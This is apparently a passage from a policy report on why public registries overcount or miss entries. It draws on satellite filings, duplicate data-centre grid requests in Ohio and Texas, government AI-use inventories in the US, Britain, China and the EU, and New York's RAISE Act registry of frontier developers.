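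Falle and colleagues conclude that the milestones have not been particularly effective at deterring speculative filings, since governments filed for over 900,000 satellites after the conference adopted them. Their conclusion about deterrence is fair, and the milestones' design helps explain it, because a company loses nothing by exaggerating. If it files for 10,000 satellites and launches 2,000, it ends up with rights to 2,000, as it would have with an honest filing, but it has also held a claim to the other 8,000 for over a decade.

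The milestones could still remove false entries, but it is too early to tell whether they will. A filing made just after the conference in November 2019 doesn't have to meet the 10% milestone until late 2028. Falle and colleagues also couldn't test whether the seven-year deadline works, because none of the filings they counted was seven years old by the end of 2022.

National regulators can set tighter deadlines. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required Amazon to have at least half of its Kuiper constellation operating by July 2026, or risk losing some of its rights to spectrum. The ITU has no enforcement powers and depends on national regulators.

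Of the four remedies, only the cost-recovery charges have any reported effect, and nobody seems to have quantified it. Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large filings, limits on the size of constellations, or bonds that operators get back once they remove their satellites from orbit. In *One million paper satellites*, Wright and Falle think such changes might have to wait for the 2027 conference or the next one in 2031.

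According to *SNIFFLES I*, ITU staff said informally that filings had reached 1.8 million satellites by November 2025. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier count of one million, because Falle and colleagues removed duplicates and the ITU staff may not have. Scientific American's *It's time to speak out against the unchecked growth of satellite megaconstellations* reports that SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million more satellites as an orbital data centre. If AI companies do move computing into orbit, a registry of computing clusters would have the same problem with paper satellites.

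### Why one data centre appears in several queues

AI companies compete for electricity. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the local utility may need years to build the lines for it. The developer files a grid request, the utility studies it, and the project joins a queue.

A developer that wants one data centre has good reason to request grid power in several places. It might ask for 1 GW in each of five states, including Ohio and Texas, then build wherever the power comes first. These requests aren't exactly lies, because the developer would build at any of the sites if its turn came up, but at most one will lead to a data centre. If each utility adds 1 GW to its forecast, the country appears to need 5 GW for a project that will use only 1 GW.

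Each utility could correct for this by counting only a fifth of the request, but it would have to know about the other four. Developers often keep their plans secret from competitors and landowners, and may file under different company names. Some requests come from people who hope to secure a power connection and then sell the site.

Henry, in *Large Load Update*, reports that the demand under study in Texas rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in 11 months. By June 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had a queue of 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026)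 infers from this that much of the queue is unlikely to be built.

ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that forecasts by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, imply that the state must more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but that ERCOT itself considers them wrong because of the influx of data centre requests. If utilities build for demand that never arrives, other customers may have to pay for the unused lines and power stations. If utilities ignore the forecasts and the demand is real, the state could face high prices and blackouts.

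A large queue can also make a forecaster too confident. When American Electric Power (AEP), a utility group that serves several states, explained its forecast to the regional grid operator PJM, it argued that the size of its queue offered protection against some loads failing to appear. With 30 GW of requests and a forecast of 10 GW, for example, two-thirds of the requested capacity could go unbuilt and the forecast would still come true. This works if projects fail for unrelated reasons, such as one developer losing its financing and another failing to get a water permit. It works less well if many of the requests are duplicates, because a developer that decides to build in Texas will also cancel its request in Ohio. A fall in demand for AI would also affect most of the queue at once.

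### AEP Ohio's tariff, before and after

AEP's Ohio subsidiary offers the closest thing to a test of how a queue responds to higher costs. In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing new data centre agreements in central Ohio because it didn't have enough transmission capacity. Requests kept accumulating and reached about 30 GW. In May 2024 the company asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for a special tariff (a set of prices and conditions) for data centres.

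PUCO (2025) approved a settlement on 9 July 2025, and AEP Ohio's data centre tariff took effect two weeks later. The tariff applies to new data centres of 25 megawatts (MW) or more, and existing customers are exempt for now (AEP Ohio, *Data Center Tariff*). A data centre must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. Customers may also have to post collateral, and to pay a fee if they leave early.

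Developers already in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay for it. The law firm Vorys put the price at $10,000 to $100,000, depending partly on the project's size. If a developer missed the deadline, AEP Ohio treated its request as withdrawn, and the developer would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

The queue reportedly fell 57%, from about 30 GW to 13 GW. AEP Ohio presents this as a sign that the tariff works, but critics disagree, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The comparison warrants caution for several reasons.

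The initial figure of 30 GW may have been too high. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, complains that AEP gave regulators no concrete evidence for it. AEP Ohio had an interest in a high figure while it was asking for the tariff, and later in a low one as evidence that the tariff had worked. The two figures also measure different things, since the first counted requests developers made during a moratorium, when nobody could sign a contract, and the second counted those whose developers were ready to pay for a study.

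Even if both figures are right, the fall doesn't show that the missing 17 GW was speculative. Some developers may have taken real projects to a state with easier terms or decided to generate their own power. Others may have missed the deadline. The study fee alone probably drove away few serious companies, since $100,000 is trivial for a project that costs billions. The long commitment to pay for unused capacity is a more likely deterrent, but AEP Ohio introduced it together with the fee and the deadline, so their effects can't be separated.

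A general slump in demand is a less convincing explanation for the fall. The Texas queue was still growing in the summer of 2026, and AEP still expected demand to double by 2030, according to WYSU (2026). AEP Ohio's change in terms therefore very likely caused a large part of the fall. It will take several years to find out how much more accurate the queue became, by comparing the 13 GW with what developers actually built. If AEP Ohio kept the list of withdrawn projects, it could also check how many appeared elsewhere.

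Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff settlement and proposed an alternative. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents households, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that this alternative would have moved more of the costs onto residential bills. The manufacturers objected that a utility shouldn't be able to single out one industry. News From The States reported that PUCO rejected an appeal from both groups.

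### Texas softens its rules and audits its queue

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers any new or expanded grid connection where demand at one site exceeds 75 MW. It requires developers to prove they own, lease or otherwise control the site, to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and to put up financial security for each megawatt. They must also disclose any "substantially similar" requests, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. This disclosure rule directly addresses duplicate requests and places almost no burden on honest developers.

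The state's Public Utility Commission, which had to work out the details, published a draft rule in March 2026. Boldt calculates in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* that a 1 GW data centre would have had to post $50 million under this draft. The draft also included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the final rule, adopted on 18 September 2026, removed the non-refundable fee and gave customers longer to start using their power.

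Under the new terms described in Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), starting a study costs a flat $100,000, whatever the project's size. A customer can fall up to 24 months behind its schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest. A company that reserves 1 GW and never builds could therefore hold that capacity for two years past its planned opening date and get most of its security back.

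While the commission was relaxing the rules for entering the queue, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data centre connections on 3 August 2026 and ordered an audit of every data centre request. The queue had by then reached 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities, and those who don't could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres and aimed to finish by December (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

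The accuracy of a survey of this kind depends on the evidence it requires. Sworn statements alone proved unreliable in the US trade mark pilot. A Texas developer can easily write that its project has financing, but would find it harder to produce a signed loan agreement or an order for transformers. Ownership records should help more, because they could show that several companies in the queue belong to the same parent.

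The audit also delayed Batch Zero, ERCOT's first attempt to study large requests together. State regulators had approved the process only in June, after reducing its non-refundable fees (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). Studying projects in batches lets ERCOT plan lines for all of them at once and compare similar requests.

Stopping the whole queue for an audit is expensive. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, a research company, that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt, six times the abandoned fee of $50 million per gigawatt. The comparison is rough, because $15 billion is the top of the estimate and every applicant would have paid the fee. Still, after charging little to join the queue,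 Texas imposed a large cost on the developers who were closest to building.

### Federal action in 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity transmission, but most of the Texas grid lies outside its authority. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered regional grid operators elsewhere to deal with problems in their rules for large loads. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that one commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own.

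In October, FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, whose territory includes Ohio. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying requests from data centres and power stations together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for data centres that bring their own power supply, and making costs clearer.

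A single review across PJM could reveal a developer who files with two utilities in its territory, if PJM can identify who is behind each request. It would miss a developer who files in both Ohio and Texas, because PJM does not cover Texas. The ITU, by contrast, receives every government's satellite filings in one database, even if it struggles to match them. If each state or country registered planned AI clusters separately, registrars would have the same difficulty as PJM in finding duplicates. They would need a common identifier for each owner and a way to compare lists.

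### Deposits, site control and milestones compared

Suppose a developer wants to build one 1 GW data centre but holds places in five grid queues, four of them spare. If each queue charges $100,000 for a study, the spare places cost $400,000. If each requires a refundable $50 million deposit for two years, and the developer's cost of capital is 8% a year, each spare place costs $8 million in financing, or $32 million for all four. If the deposit is non-refundable, the four spare places cost $200 million.

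The incentives differ greatly, but even $200 million may not stop everyone. A 1 GW AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars with its chips, and getting power a year early could be worth billions to its owner, so a rich company might consider four spare places reasonable insurance. The deposit would better deter a speculator with no customer or financing who hopes to sell a place in the queue.

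Requiring proof of site control keeps out applicants who have not secured a site. It does little to catch duplicate requests, because a developer can control land in five states, often by buying an option on it rather than the land itself. A landowner with no plans to build would also pass. The satellite industry's due-diligence rules require something closer to a real commitment, because a launch contract is difficult to get without money and a design. For a planned AI cluster, the equivalent might be a confirmed order for chips, which the supplier could verify.

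Of these remedies, only milestones test whether anything is being built. They work slowly, and the time allowed has to suit the thing registered. Seven years may be reasonable for a satellite system, and two years past the opening date may be reasonable, if generous, for a data centre. A training run can be over in a few months, so an entry for a planned run should probably lapse if the developer hasn't started within weeks of the date it gave. The penalty for missing a milestone also has to go beyond losing what the entrant was never going to use, or the milestone will have the same weakness as the ITU's.

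Deposits also hurt some serious developers, because they select for access to cash, which is only partly a sign that a developer intends to build. At $50,000 per megawatt, a 75 MW data centre would require a deposit of $3.75 million, a small share of its final cost. Google could pay that from cash on hand, but a small developer may have to find the money before it has signed a customer, and banks are reluctant to lend until it has.

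Upfront commitments are a particular problem for projects that depend on public money. A company seeking a tax break or a state grant typically has to show that its project wouldn't be viable without one. National Law Review's *The "But For" Dilemma* (2026) points out that this is harder to argue if the company has already bought the land and posted a large deposit. A university or public research body planning an AI cluster might be unable to commit any money until a government had approved its grant. Bonds for each satellite would similarly be hardest on small countries trying to enter the industry.

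Charging according to the number of live requests from the same owner could reduce this harm. The first request might need only a small deposit, with a larger one for each request after that. A small developer with one project would be mostly unaffected, but it would be expensive for a company to file five requests as insurance against delay. This would require knowing who owns each applicant, which Texas now asks.

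Forecasters can also stop adding up entries that mean different things, which requires no deposit. A request with no land secured, one with a signed contract and one with a building under construction shouldn't count equally towards a total. If an AI registry recorded planned, financed and operating clusters separately, an inflated plan could still mislead investors, but it would not change the government's estimate of the computing power that exists.

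## Public registers of AI systems in the United States, Britain and China

US federal agencies have to report which of their AI projects are planned and which are in use. In their inventories for the 2022 fiscal year, they omitted this information for 346 of 1,241 entries. Britain, China and the European Union have set up their own registers. All of them list uses of AI, or services built on it, rather than the underlying models. Errors are best documented in the American inventories because auditors have reviewed them several times.

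### How the US inventories work

President Trump introduced the inventories by executive order in December 2020, and Congress required them by law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues the instructions and has changed them repeatedly. Each entry describes a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

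For the 2025 inventory, US federal agencies had to list AI in development, on trial or in use, whether they had built it or bought it. They could leave out most basic and applied research, but not research meant to produce a tool for the agency itself. Agencies had to send the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) by 22 December 2025 and publish it by 28 January 2026. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year but requires only changes connected with new rules for riskier systems. A tool that an agency adopts in February can therefore stay off the public list for almost a year.

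An agency that stops using a system must list it as retired in the next inventory and can then remove the entry. No other system may reuse its identification number. Readers can therefore distinguish a system the agency has retired from one it forgot to list. But agencies may delete the identification numbers from the public version, so outsiders can easily lose track of a system whose name has changed.

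### What GAO found in 2023

GAO, whose trade mark figures appeared earlier, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had listed at least one use of AI, and 15 of those had incomplete or inaccurate entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives these details:

| Error | Agencies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | At least 346 |
| Project stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
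| Research that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Not AI, as the agency later decided | 2 | At least 15 |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 |

Agencies said the errors came from staff mistakes and different readings of the instructions, among other things. State Department officials had listed research projects because they expected the projects to come into use later. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a project's stage because, its officials said, none of the permitted answers fitted and the form had no "other" option.

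An online form that rejected blank fields would have prevented many of these errors. It might also have produced some false answers, because officials would have had to choose an option even when none of them fit.

GAO looked for gaps, duplicates and departures from the instructions, but these checks can't reveal a system that an agency never listed. The Small Business Administration (SBA), for example, had reported no uses of AI. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* revealed in May 2026 that SBA had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. SBA officials had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer.

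GAO recommended that all 15 agencies with faulty inventories correct them. It found that the 2023 inventories supplied by two of them, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, still had gaps. GAO's website listed all 15 recommendations as open in April 2026, but its progress notes date from 2024, so some agencies may have corrected their inventories since.

### Missing systems at the tax agency

Auditors inspected the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more closely, looking for systems that should have been in its inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 active ones in June 2025. Much of that growth came from late reporting, as at least 43 projects had begun before the first list came out but didn't appear until 2023 or later. Judged by the later rules, the first list missed about four-fifths of the IRS's AI projects (43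 of 53). In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting insider threats, but it didn't list the tool until June 2025.

GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.

GAO also found AI systems that the IRS had left out altogether, including those of ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me used AI. Criminal investigators had also omitted several commercial tools for gathering evidence online. They told GAO that the rules on such tools were unclear, and that listing them might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

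Purchasing records could have exposed some of these omissions, but the IRS had thousands of contract documents that nobody had checked for AI. Procurement officials pointed out that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology, but an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. The IRS already had software, listed in its AI inventory, that could search the full text of its contracts.

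Staff cuts made the inventory worse. In 2024 the IRS had introduced reviews in which a central team met the people responsible for a system to check its entry. It suspended the reviews in early 2025, and the team began to accept entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials argued that a partial entry was better than none. They were probably right, if somebody later fills in the rest. An "incomplete" label would at least have warned readers.

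GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one entry. The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose audits based on the risk of tax evasion or error. GAO wanted a separate entry for each use because the risks could differ, but the IRS kept a single entry because the goals were similar. With the definition of an entry this loose, the IRS could have reported more or fewer than 126 uses without changing any of its systems. The same disagreement would arise in a model registry over which versions belong to one "family".

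The Small Business Administration (SBA) compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024 and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials later couldn't tell the Government Accountability Office why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026. It listed seven uses as having become operational in 2025, but SBA officials said all seven were still in early development and had no end users.

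### Why the totals jump

NASA's figures show most clearly that definitions affect the totals. The agency listed 390 uses of AI in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the latest jump came from including research and development projects, not from any major change in use. In 2023 GAO had named NASA among the agencies that wrongly listed research, so removing those projects may explain much of the earlier fall. The IRS had a similar problem with regression models, a basic statistical technique, because agencies had to include all of them in 2023 but not in 2024.

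The growth rate of AI uses across the US federal government is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives almost the same total but reports growth of 105%. The rates differ because Global Government Forum's 2024 figure is 1,757, while Brookings' growth rate implies about 2,140 (3,611 ÷ 1.69). Agencies that filed late for 2024 could explain the gap.

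Agencies' lists can change after the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 list on 10 February 2026, about two weeks late. By May, EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) offered a revised spreadsheet dated 4 May and a plain-data version dated 7 April, so the two may not match. Corrections are welcome, but if a register changes without keeping dated copies, people who count its entries in different months can get different totals.

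### The high-impact label

US federal agencies have to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and monitoring it afterwards. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using these systems. FedScoop reports that around that date several agencies altered their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain entries. One would expect strategic entries for this label in a duty registry, because the agency that decides whether it applies also has to do the extra work.

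The evidence is only suggestive. Brookings used agency and name to match just over 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the matched entries in the riskier category in 2024, 175 stayed and 32 left, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight entries moved into it.

The test had also changed between the two years. The Biden administration's version covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Agencies gave the new wording as their reason in more than half of the 32 cases. Valerie Wirtschafter, who carried out the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the new definition is extremely narrow. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden policy, thinks the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. An official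 could say that an AI system only advises the human who makes the decision, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

Because identification numbers were missing, Brookings could match only about half of the 2024 entries, which makes the question harder to settle. The unmatched entries may have had their labels removed more often or less often than the matched ones.

Even among systems that kept the high-impact label, more than 85% of those in use lacked some of the required information about precautions. This figure measures the quality of the entries, not the safety of the systems, since an agency may have tested a system and failed to record it. OMB could find these blanks with a simple computer check, yet many remain in the published version, so the reporting rule is evidently poorly enforced.

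### Britain's transparency records

Britain's register is much smaller and has a narrower scope. Public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. They would need to publish a record for a chatbot on a benefits website, but not for a program that sorts a department's internal emails.

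The government launched the standard in 2021 as a voluntary scheme. In February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to use it, and the requirement took effect in phases from the following month, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Detailed rules on scope and exemptions followed in December, in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The number of published records rose slowly at first:

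| Date | Records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | More than 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

At the time of the first count, only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reports. A year later, Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts warned in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and asked for a report on departments' compliance within six months. The later rise suggests that the duty and the political pressure worked, at least in getting records published.

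No one knows what share of the AI tools that need a record have one. The British government has told Parliament that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*. Each organisation identifies its own tools and writes records for those it finds.

The Government Digital Service, the agency in charge, reports in *Working in the open* that by December 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as of March 2025. It says this gives "a full picture" of central government services. That claim is too strong, because the target left out every tool that departments adopted or discovered after March. It also left out the public bodies attached to departments, and the agency began helping those bodies map their tools only in July 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, which gives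 the count of 125, says more records are coming.

A department that overlooks a tool can therefore still meet the target. If British officials know as little about their contractors' software as IRS officials did, the maps are probably incomplete. An obvious test would be to compare the records with the government's AI-related contracts, of which there are hundreds, according to Computer Weekly. Many of the contracts will be for tools outside the scheme, so the comparison would show what to ask departments about, but not how many records are missing.

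In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the published records increase public understanding and trust, which is separate from whether the records are accurate. A clearly written record could increase understanding and trust even if it describes a version of the tool that the department has since replaced.

### China's filing lists

China's registers cover private companies and involve a review by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Under rules in force since March 2022, a company has ten working days after launching a service to file any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, such as one that chooses videos for a social media feed. The filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, the product and the company's own risk assessment. CAC then has 30 working days to publish an entry and issue a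 number, which the company must display in its app with a link to the entry.

Deadlines are triggered by specific events rather than set on a fixed schedule. A company must report changes to its filing within ten working days and deregister within 20 working days of closing the service. If it obtained its entry with false information, CAC can revoke the entry and impose a fine. The maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), so a large company has much more reason to fear losing permission to operate.

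In China, generative AI services for the public have gone through a tougher procedure since August 2023. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and put a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. Many of the unacceptable answers described in the standard are political. The procedure checks a model's behaviour at the time of filing, and a company may change the model soon afterwards.

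The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 302 generative AI services that had completed its filing process by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. These are running totals, so they don't show how many services are still operating or still match their filings.

Outsiders can check little of what companies tell CAC. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, studied the first public entries in 2022 and found that they left out much of what companies had to report, for example about their training data. A researcher can confirm that a service has an entry, but would struggle to show that a confidential description is out of date. China's short deadlines may keep its register more accurate than the American inventories, but no public evidence can confirm this.

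### The EU's high-risk database

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must register a system before selling it and keep the entry up to date, including whether the system is still on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see.

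The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed narrowing the database to reduce paperwork. The original Act requires a provider to register a system that falls into a high-risk category even if the provider considers it exempt, and the Commission wanted to drop that requirement.

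In 2025, American agencies' inventories included 110 systems that the agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Analysts could question those decisions because the entries were public. If a European provider can exempt itself without registering, a wrong decision will probably stay hidden until somebody complains about the system.

### Uses of AI and frontier models

A government could learn little about frontier models from any of these registers, partly because hundreds of entries can rely on the same model. The American form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model or its training compute. A company could replace the model used in an agency's chatbot several times a year, and the agency's entry would still be correct.

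The federal inventory gives the least detail on some of the heaviest use of frontier models. For 20 common purposes, including drafting documents and writing code, OMB lets agencies certify that they use AI without describing each system, unless it is high-impact. This spares them many near-identical entries. But an OMB official told FedScoop's conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, and the inventory could show that use as only a few ticked boxes.

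The error rates in federal agencies' inventories are also a poor guide to those in a register of frontier models. A federal agency makes no profit from a false entry and pays no fine for one, so its mistakes come mostly from confusion, staff turnover and lack of time. A frontier developer knows which models it has trained and can afford lawyers to read the definitions, but it may have commercial reasons to describe a model favourably or keep it off the list. China's registers cover companies with such motives, but they apply only to services for the public, so they miss models used only internally.

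The IRS's reviews took too much staff time because staff had to meet the owners of each of more than a hundred systems, many of them minor. The registrar of a frontier registry with a few dozen models could hold such a meeting for every entry, and would have more to learn from each.

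## Registration of frontier developers and models in New York and the European Union

New York's registry of frontier developers, compulsory from 1 January 2027, should be small enough for its staff to meet every developer on it. It lists companies, not models, so most entries will stay accurate for a long time but contain little information. The European Union requires developers to notify it of each of their largest models, so its officials get more information but also have more to keep up to date.

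### Who files in New York

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law requires large frontier developers to register. According to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even partly in New York, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the scheme's costs. The wider law containing the section, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, so it may have to register before the training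 run reaches the threshold.

The word "develop" closes a gap in the 2024 proposal, which required registration only when a model reached the public. A company that uses a model only for its own research must register in New York if some of the work happens there.

The revenue test also exempts a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no product, however large its model is, because it earns almost nothing. Two New York legislators introduced a bill in October 2026 that would cover companies based on their spending, with a threshold of $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Spending appears in a company's accounts much as revenue does, although a company near the threshold could dispute which of its research counts.

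### What the statement contains

Each disclosure statement gives:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- a first, second and third contact for questions from government.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or there is a "material change" in the information reported.

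Asking for three contacts is a sensible precaution against staff turnover. At the Small Business Administration, nobody could explain a missing AI inventory because the staff responsible had left. Three contacts are less likely to all leave within two years than a single contact is to leave, unless the three work in the same small team.

The renewal rule is weaker because it doesn't specify how many days a developer has to report a material change, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov allows 30 days for new contact details and China's algorithm register allows ten working days for any change. It also doesn't define "material", so a developer whose third contact resigns could reasonably think the news can wait. The rule about selling a model is odd because the statement doesn't identify any models. If one registered developer sold a model to another, the seller would presumably have to renew, but its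 new statement could be identical to the old one.

The office could fix much of this without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act separately lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask for the name and release date of every frontier model, and set a deadline of, say, 15 days for reporting changes.

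The office must publish a list of developers that have filed. It has to leave out the contacts, but it isn't required to publish the rest of each statement. An outsider who sees only the names could notice that a well-known company is absent, but not that an address is wrong or an owner is missing. Adding the date of each developer's last filing would at least show which entries are old.

### The portal and its staff

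New York's registrar is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before developers' 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

DIGIT was still very new. Its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, had joined in September (Spangler, 2026: *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff who knew technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the scheme, and the state promised more full-time staff within months (WRFA, 2026: *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November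 and was still hiring for it.

A handful of people may be enough to run the registry itself. In October 2025 outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the revenue test further reduces the number covered. One official could compare a few dozen short statements with public records in a week or two. But the same office also receives reports of serious safety incidents, due within 72 hours, and quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, so checks of registry details such as addresses will stop in any week when an incident report comes in.

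### Ownership lists and stock market flotations

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only current owners of 50% or more.

A private developer worth $500 billion would have to name every investor with at least 5%, a stake worth $25 billion, in its statement. If it went public a month later, it would have to name only a majority owner, if it had one, so an investor could hold shares worth $200 billion without being named. The developer would probably have to renew its statement because its ownership had changed, and the new statement would replace a long list of owners with a short or empty one.

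American securities law partly makes up for this loss by requiring anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake publicly. DIGIT could link to those disclosures, which are likely to be more up to date than a statement that developers renew every two years. But the registry would still have no record of past owners.

A list of large shareholders can also miss the person in control. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta's shares but has a majority of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. The Act doesn't define an ownership "interest", so a company controlled this way could argue that it has nobody to list.

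Britain's company register shows the risk of relying on companies to declare their own owners. Since 2016 most British companies have had to name anyone who controls them, generally through more than 25% of the shares or votes. The registrar, Companies House, had little power to question what they filed, and in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners who were under two years old. Companies House gained powers to query and reject suspicious filings in March 2024. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors to verify their identity, and gave existing directors and owners a transition period. Identity checks can remove invented people, but they can't show whether a real person is holding shares for somebody else. Companies House also has more than five million companies to check. DIGIT has far fewer developers to check, so it could read every private developer's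 register of shareholders, which would be a much better check than waiting for a suspicious name.

### What a missing or false statement costs

After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file or to correct false information, plus any share of costs the developer owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, about 0.07% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is less than 0.002% of revenue.

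The Act also lets the attorney general sue a large developer for failing to transmit a required document, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the courts count the disclosure statement as such a document, which seems the natural reading, failing to file it for a year could cost a developer a total of $1.365 million, or about 0.27% of $500 million.

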